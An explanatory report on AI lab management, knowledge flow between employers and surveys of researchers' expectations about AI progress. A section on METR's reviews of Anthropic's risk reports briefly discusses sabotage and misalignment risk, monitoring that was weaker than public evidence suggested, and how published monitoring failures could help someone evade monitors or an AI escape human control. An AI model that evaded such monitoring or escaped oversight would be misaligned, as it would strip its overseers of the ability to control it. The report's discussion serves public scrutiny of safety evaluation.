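Managers also decide which results enter the main model. By then a proposed change has usually passed its tests on smaller models, and managers must decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a change would save $3 million on a $100 million training run, but a failure would force the team to restart halfway through and lose $50 million. The change is worth including only if the chance of failure is below 6%. A cautious manager might reject it even at 2%, because a restart also delays the release and nobody can estimate such a small probability well from a few trials. A manager may therefore reject a change even when the researcher is right about its benefits.

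The last decision is when to release the model. A popular model brings in revenue but uses chips that researchers want. Customers, safety evaluators and competitors also affect the timing. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling while acknowledging that it was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". This makes sense for a company that gets its revenue from Tinker and has no plans to make money from Inkling directly (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). Sutskever took nearly the opposite position at Safe Superintelligence, saying that the company might release nothing until it had made a fundamental breakthrough in safety.

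### What managers see and what they miss

Unlike most staff, senior managers see the whole plan. They know the budget, which projects have been cancelled and how different teams' methods compare. They may also see private forecasts for the next model and how accurate previous forecasts were.

Managers mostly see results after other people have selected and summarised them. Suppose a team tests 20 changes that have no effect, on a benchmark where chance moves each result with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to raise the score by about 1.9 points. If the team uses agents to test 200 such changes, the best will appear to raise it by about 2.7. A manager who sees only the best result will believe the team has found an improvement, even if everyone involved is honest.

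The manager can ask how many changes the team tried and have someone else repeat the best one; the repeat would on average show no gain. Teams competing for chips have little reason to suggest this themselves. Repeating a result also takes compute, and a manager responsible for hundreds of people can't look into every result.

Some faults don't show up in a summary. A manager who saw only SmolLM3's error curve, for example, would have missed the bug that a comparison with SmolLM2 revealed. Managers who still run experiments are more likely to ask for the right comparison, but they have less time for experiments as their teams grow.

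The founder of a small start-up is usually closer to the results than the head of a large laboratory. Dean's company has 43 employees, so he can talk to the person who ran an experiment and read the logs. But he has fewer past runs to compare them with, and no rival team in the company trying another approach. Fundraising and recruitment also take up some of a founder's attention. The heads of large laboratories have more results to compare, but usually depend on several layers of colleagues to interpret them.

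A manager at a large laboratory can close a failing project and move its staff, but a founder whose only idea isn't working has to find another one or persuade investors to wait. The founder is therefore more tempted to read an ambiguous result as progress.

### Who is listening

When founders and research managers talk about AI progress, their audience includes people whose money, labour or approval they need. Dean's post, for example, announces a funding round, thanks the investors and invites applications. It also says that "based on various metrics" his team is at least ten times as productive per person as what it has seen elsewhere. Dean has spent decades building systems at Google, so he knows what a productive team looks like. But he names none of the metrics, and agents make it easy to produce more code and experiments without learning more from them. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop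 Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that the company's commercial plans remain undefined, so customers can't yet check the claim.

The facts about a funding round can come from someone with a stake in it. In September 2026, reports circulated that Thinking Machines Lab was raising $1 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, corrected the figure to $5–6 billion, with about half coming from the chip maker Nvidia. The detail came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing backer that was briefing its own investors and had good reason to want its stake to look valuable. Nvidia gains if the start-up spends the money on Nvidia's chips.

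Founders can also have an incentive to be pessimistic about current methods. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs on the view that today's models are good at generating content but lack the grounding and causal understanding they would need in the physical world. His company looks more attractive if the prospects for language models are poor, while a manager at Anthropic or OpenAI has the opposite interest. Both may sincerely believe what they say, and probably chose their jobs because they believed it. Since both have a commercial interest in their position, that interest can't be used to decide who is right.

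A laboratory leader who warns that AI is dangerous may invite regulation, but the warning also implies that the company's technology is powerful, and it can help with hiring. An OpenAI investor quoted in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) said that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks, while also previewing a product. Her commercial interest doesn't make her wrong, and as a former OpenAI executive she had seen how such checks work in practice.

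The best reason to listen to founders and managers is that they have the widest view. An ordinary researcher can only guess whether a laboratory will have enough compute next year, or whether several teams are running into the same obstacle. Discounting everyone with a financial interest would also exclude most people at the large laboratories, including junior staff with shares. It seems better to trust leaders most about plans and budgets, and less about whether a particular experiment worked, unless they publish enough for others to check.

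PSI's claim to have proved a theorem easily passes this test. So does Thinking Machines Lab's account of Inkling's abilities, because anyone with enough chips can download the model and try it. The company's admission that stronger models exist is credible for the same reason, although it did the company little harm, since its product is Tinker. Testing Dean's tenfold productivity would require a comparison that outsiders could repeat, perhaps between two teams with the same compute and problem.

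### Staff pressure on laboratory leaders in 2026

Researchers sometimes give their own accounts of how AI is progressing and try to influence what their company does about it. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly criticised its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

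At OpenAI, some researchers publicly criticised a political group that campaigns for the AI industry. Brockman then dropped plans to give it another $25 million. The company also backed an Illinois transparency bill and, very late in the process, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation.

Leading AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because so few people can do their jobs. A laboratory that loses a dozen of them may fall behind, and its rivals will gladly hire them. Pay offers like those that drew founders away from Thinking Machines Lab let researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic credibly threaten to leave. Most employees don't have this protection, and readers can't tell from a petition with 1,000 names how many of the signers have it.

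It is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast capabilities are advancing. Executives had other reasons to change course, including a public backlash and a series of safety incidents, and some had decided that regulation was coming and that it would be better to help write it. Brockman's cancelled donation is probably the clearest sign of staff influence, since the cancellation followed criticism of that particular group, but the timing doesn't prove that the criticism caused it.

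In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi sees this as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent is limited. OpenAI said the three had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the information was, but other employees may well have become more careful about what they share.

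## How knowledge passes between employers

When a laboratory finds a better way to train models, other developers usually learn about it eventually. The laboratory may publish a paper or release the model, an outside reviewer may describe part of the work, or someone who helped develop the method may move to another employer. A paper can explain the idea to the whole field, but a former team member can also describe what went wrong in early attempts.

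### What companies publish

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI used this design in its first GPT model, released about a year later. DeepMind's 2022 study of scaling laws also showed competitors how to divide a training budget between parameters and tokens.

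Google has since become more careful about what it publishes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder for staff to get permission to publish. One researcher there could not imagine the company releasing the transformer work today. Six months is a long delay if a laboratory replaces its training recipe within a year. Such reviews also affect which papers outsiders see, because a company has the least reason to hold back a method it has abandoned.

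Reports on new models contain mostly test results. According to the United Nations University's summary *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the dataset or the length of training for several of the most expensive models. Rivals can still learn from a test result alone that a method is worth looking for. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and said that it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details. Four months later DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model, R1.

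Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets the exact design of the network, because the model cannot run without it. They can also train another model on its answers, as Ai2 did with Qwen, though many companies' terms of use forbid this for closed models. But the weights contain no record of the designs the developer tried and dropped.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models and about how people use them. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from adding new questions and assessing several companies for the first time. UNU lists training data, compute and the effects of models after release as persistent gaps in disclosure. Scores varied widely in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored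 14. IBM doesn't train models at the frontier, so its openness reveals little about how the leading companies work.

### What outside reviewers can pass on

Some outsiders see confidential material and publish their judgement of it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has done this more than most. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. In March METR also read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it published its assessment as *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

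Another review, in October, shows how much withheld material can matter. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

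A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the same conclusion as the reviewers for a worse reason. The reason matters for the next model because good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but any protection that comes from limited capabilities will disappear as those capabilities grow. Jurkovic and colleagues could share this judgement but not the examples behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither, although METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

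Anthropic removed much more from METR's next large study, on the speed of Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

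METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the company down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't know some of what METR saw, whereas Raschka argues that people change laboratories too often for any company to have a technology its rivals lack. Anthropic may be too cautious, since redacting a page takes little effort, but the redactions are at least some evidence that secrets last long enough to be worth protecting.

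The public and private versions of the August report also described the speed-up in Anthropic's research differently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Both versions may be accurate, but many readers of the public one would have guessed a much lower number.

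METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on the private version of the report. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers and laboratories also compete for the same people. One METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR thinks its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies.

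Since October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Abdullahi points out in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) that such access raises questions about independence. The access should make METR's judgements better informed, but the public may see no more of the evidence than before.

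In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the writer Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that review by an auditor is not enough, because there is no agreed standard for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can develop one only if they can examine and criticise each other's evidence. Anthropic's commercial objection to publishing seems strong for estimates of algorithmic progress, which rivals could use. It is weaker for examples of poor monitoring, although publishing those might help someone evade the monitors.

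### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down. People mostly learn it by working with those who have it, so someone who had read every document in a laboratory might still be unable to repeat its work. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the sociologist Harry Collins compares learning science to learning a language or culture. He began studying tacit knowledge by following physicists who were trying to copy a new laser.

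The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory built the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The device was cheap, at perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories the technique had come from.

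Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped involved a person moving for a long period. He later added that a go-between who had never built a working laser was no help.

Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which is an effective way to withhold information because visitors don't know what to ask.

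But the people who had working lasers often didn't know why they worked. One physicist at the Canadian laboratory learned only from experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer (here an electrical component), which people then thought was insignificant. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. One British group found them impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

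The British laboratories mostly did not talk to each other, because they were competing for grants and ideas. The one that helped the others most was a government laboratory, which was far enough ahead to have little to fear from them. The leading AI companies have more to fear because they sell what they build, and a rival that catches up can take their customers.

### How well the comparison fits language models

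Developers can copy most parts of a language model exactly. A group with the same code, data and chips should get nearly the same model, even if none of its members understands every setting. Developers can therefore get from software libraries a lot of the kind of know-how that laser builders had to learn from each other.

Researchers can also reproduce an idea from written sources alone. Within days of DeepSeek's report on R1, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced one of its main findings, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to check and revise its own reasoning. The group used a small model and a simple number game, and spent about $30. Reproducing R1 itself would be much harder, because it required a strong base model and far more compute.

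The comparison with the laser fits large training runs better. A physicist could switch on a laser, see that it didn't work and try again the next day, but a laboratory may have only one or two chances a year to train its largest model. People who have watched several such runs know what a healthy one looks like. Like the inductance of the laser's transformer, the random seed that spoiled the first SmolLM3 run was a detail that hardly anyone would have thought to mention. Hugging Face's engineers have now published an account of the problem, so other teams can check their seeds without hiring one of them.

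A researcher who moves to a new company may be able to tell its staff that some of their precautions are unnecessary, which can be just as useful as knowing which ones matter. Papers rarely contain this advice, since few people write up a precaution they stopped taking.

Hiring one person may not be enough. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins places an important kind of tacit knowledge in a group rather than in any individual. This seems likely to apply to large laboratories because they divide their work so finely. A data researcher who leaves might struggle to use a familiar method without the colleagues who ran the ladder of test models. When Microsoft hired many of Olmo's developers, it got people who already knew how to work together.

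Nobody appears to have repeated Collins's study with developers of language models. Doing so would mean giving several groups the same report, letting only some of them call its authors, and comparing the results. Until someone tries this, it is hard to tell how much of the leading companies' advantage is tacit knowledge and how much is secret but simple enough to write on a page. The difference matters because a single leak could reveal a secret, while tacit knowledge would spread only as fast as people change employers or others learn it for themselves.

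Departing employees may also take less knowledge with them now that agents do some of the debugging, because the records of those repairs stay in the company's logs.

### Tracking 42,000 researchers

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), links publications to US employment records to see where AI researchers went. Earlier studies mostly had to rely on surveys or on the employers listed on papers. Publication data don't show where researchers went if they joined a company and stopped publishing.

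The economists started with authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. They searched government records for people with the same name who lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, and separately matched that institution to a list of US employers. Because several people could share a name, the economists kept the person whom payroll records showed working for that employer within two years of publication. They found a match for 63% of paper-author pairs. The resulting data cover about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

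| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| AI papers from industry | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents from industry | 86% | 95% |
| Earnings of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Earnings of the top 1% in academia | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |

Based on each sector's share of people and papers, academic researchers produced about 2.5 times as many papers per person as industry researchers at the start of the period, and about 4.5 times as many by the end.

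Some of that increase may come from the definitions. Akcigit and colleagues count people as AI researchers from their first paper onwards if they have published more in AI-related fields than in any other. Someone who wrote one paper as a student and has managed software projects ever since could still be in the data. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education, which would include hospitals and non-profit institutes such as Ai2. The 68% figure therefore covers a much broader group than the people who train language models.

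In 2015 dollars, the gap in annual earnings between the top 1% in industry and the top 1% in academia grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. The two groups contain different people, so a leading professor would not necessarily earn $1.5 million more by moving. The industry figure is probably too low because it excludes unexercised stock options and gains on shares. It also predates ChatGPT and the very large pay offers of 2025.

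After 2010, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Among researchers under 40, the increase after 2017 was in moves to companies that were over 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, which suited companies with a lot of data and computing power. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may reflect its move into the older category. Moves to younger or smaller companies stayed flat, so total departures still rose.

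Some academics work for a company without leaving their university. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and these figures miss most consulting work. Joint posts let knowledge pass in both directions, since a professor can take problems back to students even if the company's data can't be shared. Professors interviewed by Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether companies and universities still arrange such posts as often as before.

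### The effect of moving

Akcigit and colleagues measured how moving to industry changes a researcher's output by comparing people who left a university for a company with people who moved between universities. The moves took place from 2004 to 2018, and they followed each person from three years before the move to three years after. They compared people of the same age, in the same field and the same year.

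Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry published about 65% fewer papers than expected from their earlier output and the change in university movers' output. Some of this measured fall could come from university movers publishing more. For example, if both groups started at 2 papers a year, the estimate would be 65% if company movers fell to 0.7 and university movers stayed at 2. It would also be 65% if company movers fell only to 0.84 (0.42 times their earlier output) and university movers rose to 2.4 (1.2 times theirs), because 0.42 divided by 1.2 is 0.35.

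The chance of publishing in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, or about a third, so many researchers in industry still published. The number of patents rose to 6.3 times the expected level, but the chance of having any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Earnings rose by 63% more than they did for university movers.

The comparison removes some of the selection effects, which are differences due to who moves rather than to moving itself. Comparing people with their own earlier record accounts for lasting differences in talent or energy. Leaving out people who never move makes the groups more alike, because everyone in the study was willing to change jobs. The two groups' output also followed similar trends before they moved.

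The design cannot separate the effect of moving from the effect of a change of mind that led to the move. Suppose a professor grows tired of writing papers and takes a company job to build products instead. She would have published less even if she had stayed, but the study would attribute the whole fall to her move. Similar trends in earlier years don't rule this out, because she may have decided only a few months before leaving. The university movers may have the opposite bias, since someone who accepts a new academic post probably intends to keep publishing. Akcigit and colleagues also measure changes against the year before the move, and acknowledge that a job search may already have affected that year's figures.

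Moving probably causes a good part of the fall in papers, because companies restrict publication and reward other work. The 65% figure is a less reliable forecast for an academic who had no wish to leave. Whether the employer or the researcher made the choice matters less for the spread of knowledge, because other people can no longer read about the work in either case.

### Moves in 2025 and 2026

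Newspaper reports are more recent, but they mostly cover famous people. At the end of June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a list of 11 new hires for the company's superintelligence group. Most came from OpenAI, and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of Meta's recruits from that summer returned to OpenAI within weeks, which would have left them little time to pass on what they knew.

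In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days (Kahn 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). Noam Shazeer, one of the eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper, went to OpenAI. He had left Google before to start the chatbot company Character.AI, and returned in 2024 in a deal in which Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein-predicting system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

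Shazeer and Jumper probably took quite different knowledge with them. Shazeer had helped lead Google's Gemini models, so he would know which designs had worked at a scale few people have seen. Jumper's best-known work was on proteins, and he had also become interested in using language models as scientific tools. Anthropic may have wanted his judgement about scientific problems more than anything he knew about training Gemini. Kahn links the news to a fall of more than 5% in Google's share price, though this shows only what investors feared.

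Press reports miss most moves, because few researchers announce a new job and even fewer are famous enough to make the news. Suppose 400 of a laboratory's 5,000 staff (8%) leave in a year and newspapers name 20 of them. If those 20 mostly join one rival while 100 little-known engineers come the other way, readers will misjudge which laboratory gained more people from the other. The engineers might well know more about the current training run than the famous researchers do.

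Online career profiles can fill part of this gap. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks them, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But some people update their profiles late or never, and a job title rarely shows what someone worked on. The payroll data that Akcigit and colleagues used cover far more people, but they end in 2021.

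### What contracts and laws allow

Researchers who change jobs usually remain bound by a confidentiality agreement. It can cover data mixes, unpublished results and future plans, but it can't stop them from using their general skill, which in research is hard to separate from confidential knowledge. An engineer who suggests a lower learning rate to a new employer may be drawing on ten years of experience or on one confidential run, and may not know which. Copying files is easier to prove. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI.

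Non-compete clauses go further and temporarily bar someone from working for a rival. California enforces almost none of them, so a researcher in San Francisco can generally leave OpenAI one day and start at Anthropic the next. British courts may enforce a clause they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. After a year, much of their knowledge of the latest training methods would be out of date, but they would still know how to run a large experiment and when to distrust its result.

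Other agreements restrict what former employees say in public. Until 2024 OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The company dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported it, and released most former staff from the promise.

Whistleblower laws override some of these agreements. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as pretraining researchers, may have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

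These laws do little for an employee who simply thinks the company's models are much better, or much worse, than the public believes. Revealing the test results that support this view would usually break a confidentiality agreement, so the employee may have to give an opinion without the evidence.

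## What researchers in different jobs say about AI progress

Staff at the large laboratories can give opinions in interviews and surveys even when they don't publish their evidence. They generally expect faster progress than academics do. The most direct comparison of the two groups is a small interview study, and larger surveys cover only related questions.

### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

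For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at a frontier company, here meaning xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four had left one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral researcher and five PhD students. The others were two researchers at big technology companies, a start-up founder and two people at non-profits.

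Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI first helps with coding, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and eventually runs whole research projects. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Former laboratory researchers had mixed views, while most participants from other companies and non-profits expected major obstacles.

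Much of the disagreement was about research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and judging the results. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could come up with an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. The student also argued that most ideas are mediocre and that models tend to learn what is typical. A professor saw the same work as a huge search through possible designs and training settings, which AI could carry out with enough compute. He saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

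So an academic could hold the view typical of the laboratories. The sceptical student still expected AI to find ways of making pretraining significantly more efficient within a year or two. Sorting people into "clear path" and "major obstacles" hides such mixed views.

The interviewers also defined the technology loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Claude, which by May 2026 wrote most of the code merged at Anthropic, arguably meets that definition already. The remaining disagreement is about AI that doesn't need human researchers. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. This fits the participants' distinction, but doesn't show whether closing the gap will take a new idea or just more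 training.

Five participants wanted a concrete demonstration, such as AI discovering a new algorithm. PSI's AI-generated proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 seems to be the kind of result they had in mind. People had chosen the problem, but finding the proof presumably took both ideas and careful execution, so the two skills may be harder to separate than they appear in the interviews.

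### How far the interviews can be trusted

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI designs better AI at an increasing rate. Another eight came from conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

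Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but many were in the sample because they were already interested in the subject. That figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for researchers in general. The academics in the sample have probably also thought about automated AI research more than most of their colleagues.

Field identified the interview themes alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. Claude sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts, including the one on clear paths and major obstacles. The study's example prompt includes the type of organisation each participant works for. If the other prompts did the same, Claude could have read an ambiguous answer as optimistic because it came from someone at a laboratory. Hiding the employer and having a second person sort the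 transcripts would fix this with little effort.

The totals also depend on how they were calculated. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use. In the study's chart, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this, while four expected public release and the rest thought it would depend on circumstances.

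Even if the researchers were sorted perfectly by job, the groups would be very small. Suppose, hypothetically, that 6 of the 7 laboratory researchers (86%) and 4 of the 9 academics (44%) saw a clear path. If the ten optimists were distributed at random among the 16 people, at least six would be in the laboratory group about 12% of the time. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

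### What technical workers say AI does for them now

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed a larger group, 349 technical workers, about how much AI tools were already helping with their work. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers.

The survey separated speed from value. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. The person's overall speed-up is

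0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

Working faster adds little value if the extra work hardly matters. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, while the median estimate of the increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Using the same wording for each date, the median increase in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

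Start-up workers reported larger gains from AI than others, as did people who used it more. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They know about METR's earlier research, in which programmers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made its staff more accurate, but it also suggests that they may give the old result too much weight or do work that AI helps with less. The start-up result is also hard to interpret, because a new company may have more work that suits AI as well as more enthusiastic employees.

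METR has several other reasons for doubting the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual experience or strong opinions. About 70% of participants were paid an average of $200, which may have brought in some people with less interest in the subject. The answers to two of the value questions should have matched but did not.

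Seven people gave a figure of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and didn't have enough information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this person had gained speed or quantity more than value.

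METR recommends that AI companies ask managers, or staff who study productivity, how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. It would be better to ask both managers and the people they manage. Managers decide which AI tools are worth paying for, but they mostly see results that other people have selected.

These answers don't show what each group expects from future AI. A start-up programmer who works three times as fast with AI could still agree with the PhD student that it is poor at choosing research questions.

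### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the American public and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. In August 2026, 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees answered, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
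| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could do 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The question about discoveries asked what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

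The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out of the percentages. Staff could skip a question but had no such option. This difference can't explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. If 21% of the public chose "don't know" on that question and every one of them really expected such a discovery, the public figure would rise to

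0.79 × 39% + 21% ≈ 52%,

which is still far below 91%. If none of them did, it would fall to about 31%.

When the polling company repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure for the public had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month. Because the figure can change this quickly, it is best to compare surveys from the same date.

The staff survey covered every department, including people who have never trained a model, so the 91% should not be read as the view of frontier researchers. Anthropic's employees also probably differ from the average American in education, age and interest in technology, so the gap does not isolate the effect of working there. A better test would be to ask academics who study language models the same questions and compare their answers with those of Anthropic's researchers alone.

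The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports an April and May survey that asked the institute's panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests.

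One person could easily agree with both these dates and the Anthropic staff's answers, because a Nobel-level discovery takes success in one field, while the panel's milestone requires AI to beat top professionals in every field. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century. If an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that it will, and gives 2050 as the median date if it does, the expert's overall probability of the milestone arriving by 2050 is only 30%. Neither the public survey nor the panel shows whether laboratory researchers and academics would disagree if asked the same question.

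### Four explanations of the gap

Laboratory staff may expect faster progress because they have seen more of it. A former laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that the main reason was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Every couple of years, he and his colleagues had seen arguments about AI's limits proved false.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Some staff also use models that are not available to the public.

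If experience is the main cause, people should become more optimistic after joining a laboratory, especially in teams that work with the strongest models. Academics given the same access should change their minds too. In the Anthropic survey, the public and the staff had similar views of what AI could already do. This fits the explanation less well, because staff who had seen much stronger models might have been expected to rate it higher. Perhaps they learn from the speed of improvement, which is hard to judge from outside.

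Sacher and colleagues also favour differences in experience as the explanation. In both of their groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups reason about the labour market in much the same way, but it doesn't show where their different beliefs about AI came from. Some people could just as well have applied to Anthropic because they already held those beliefs.

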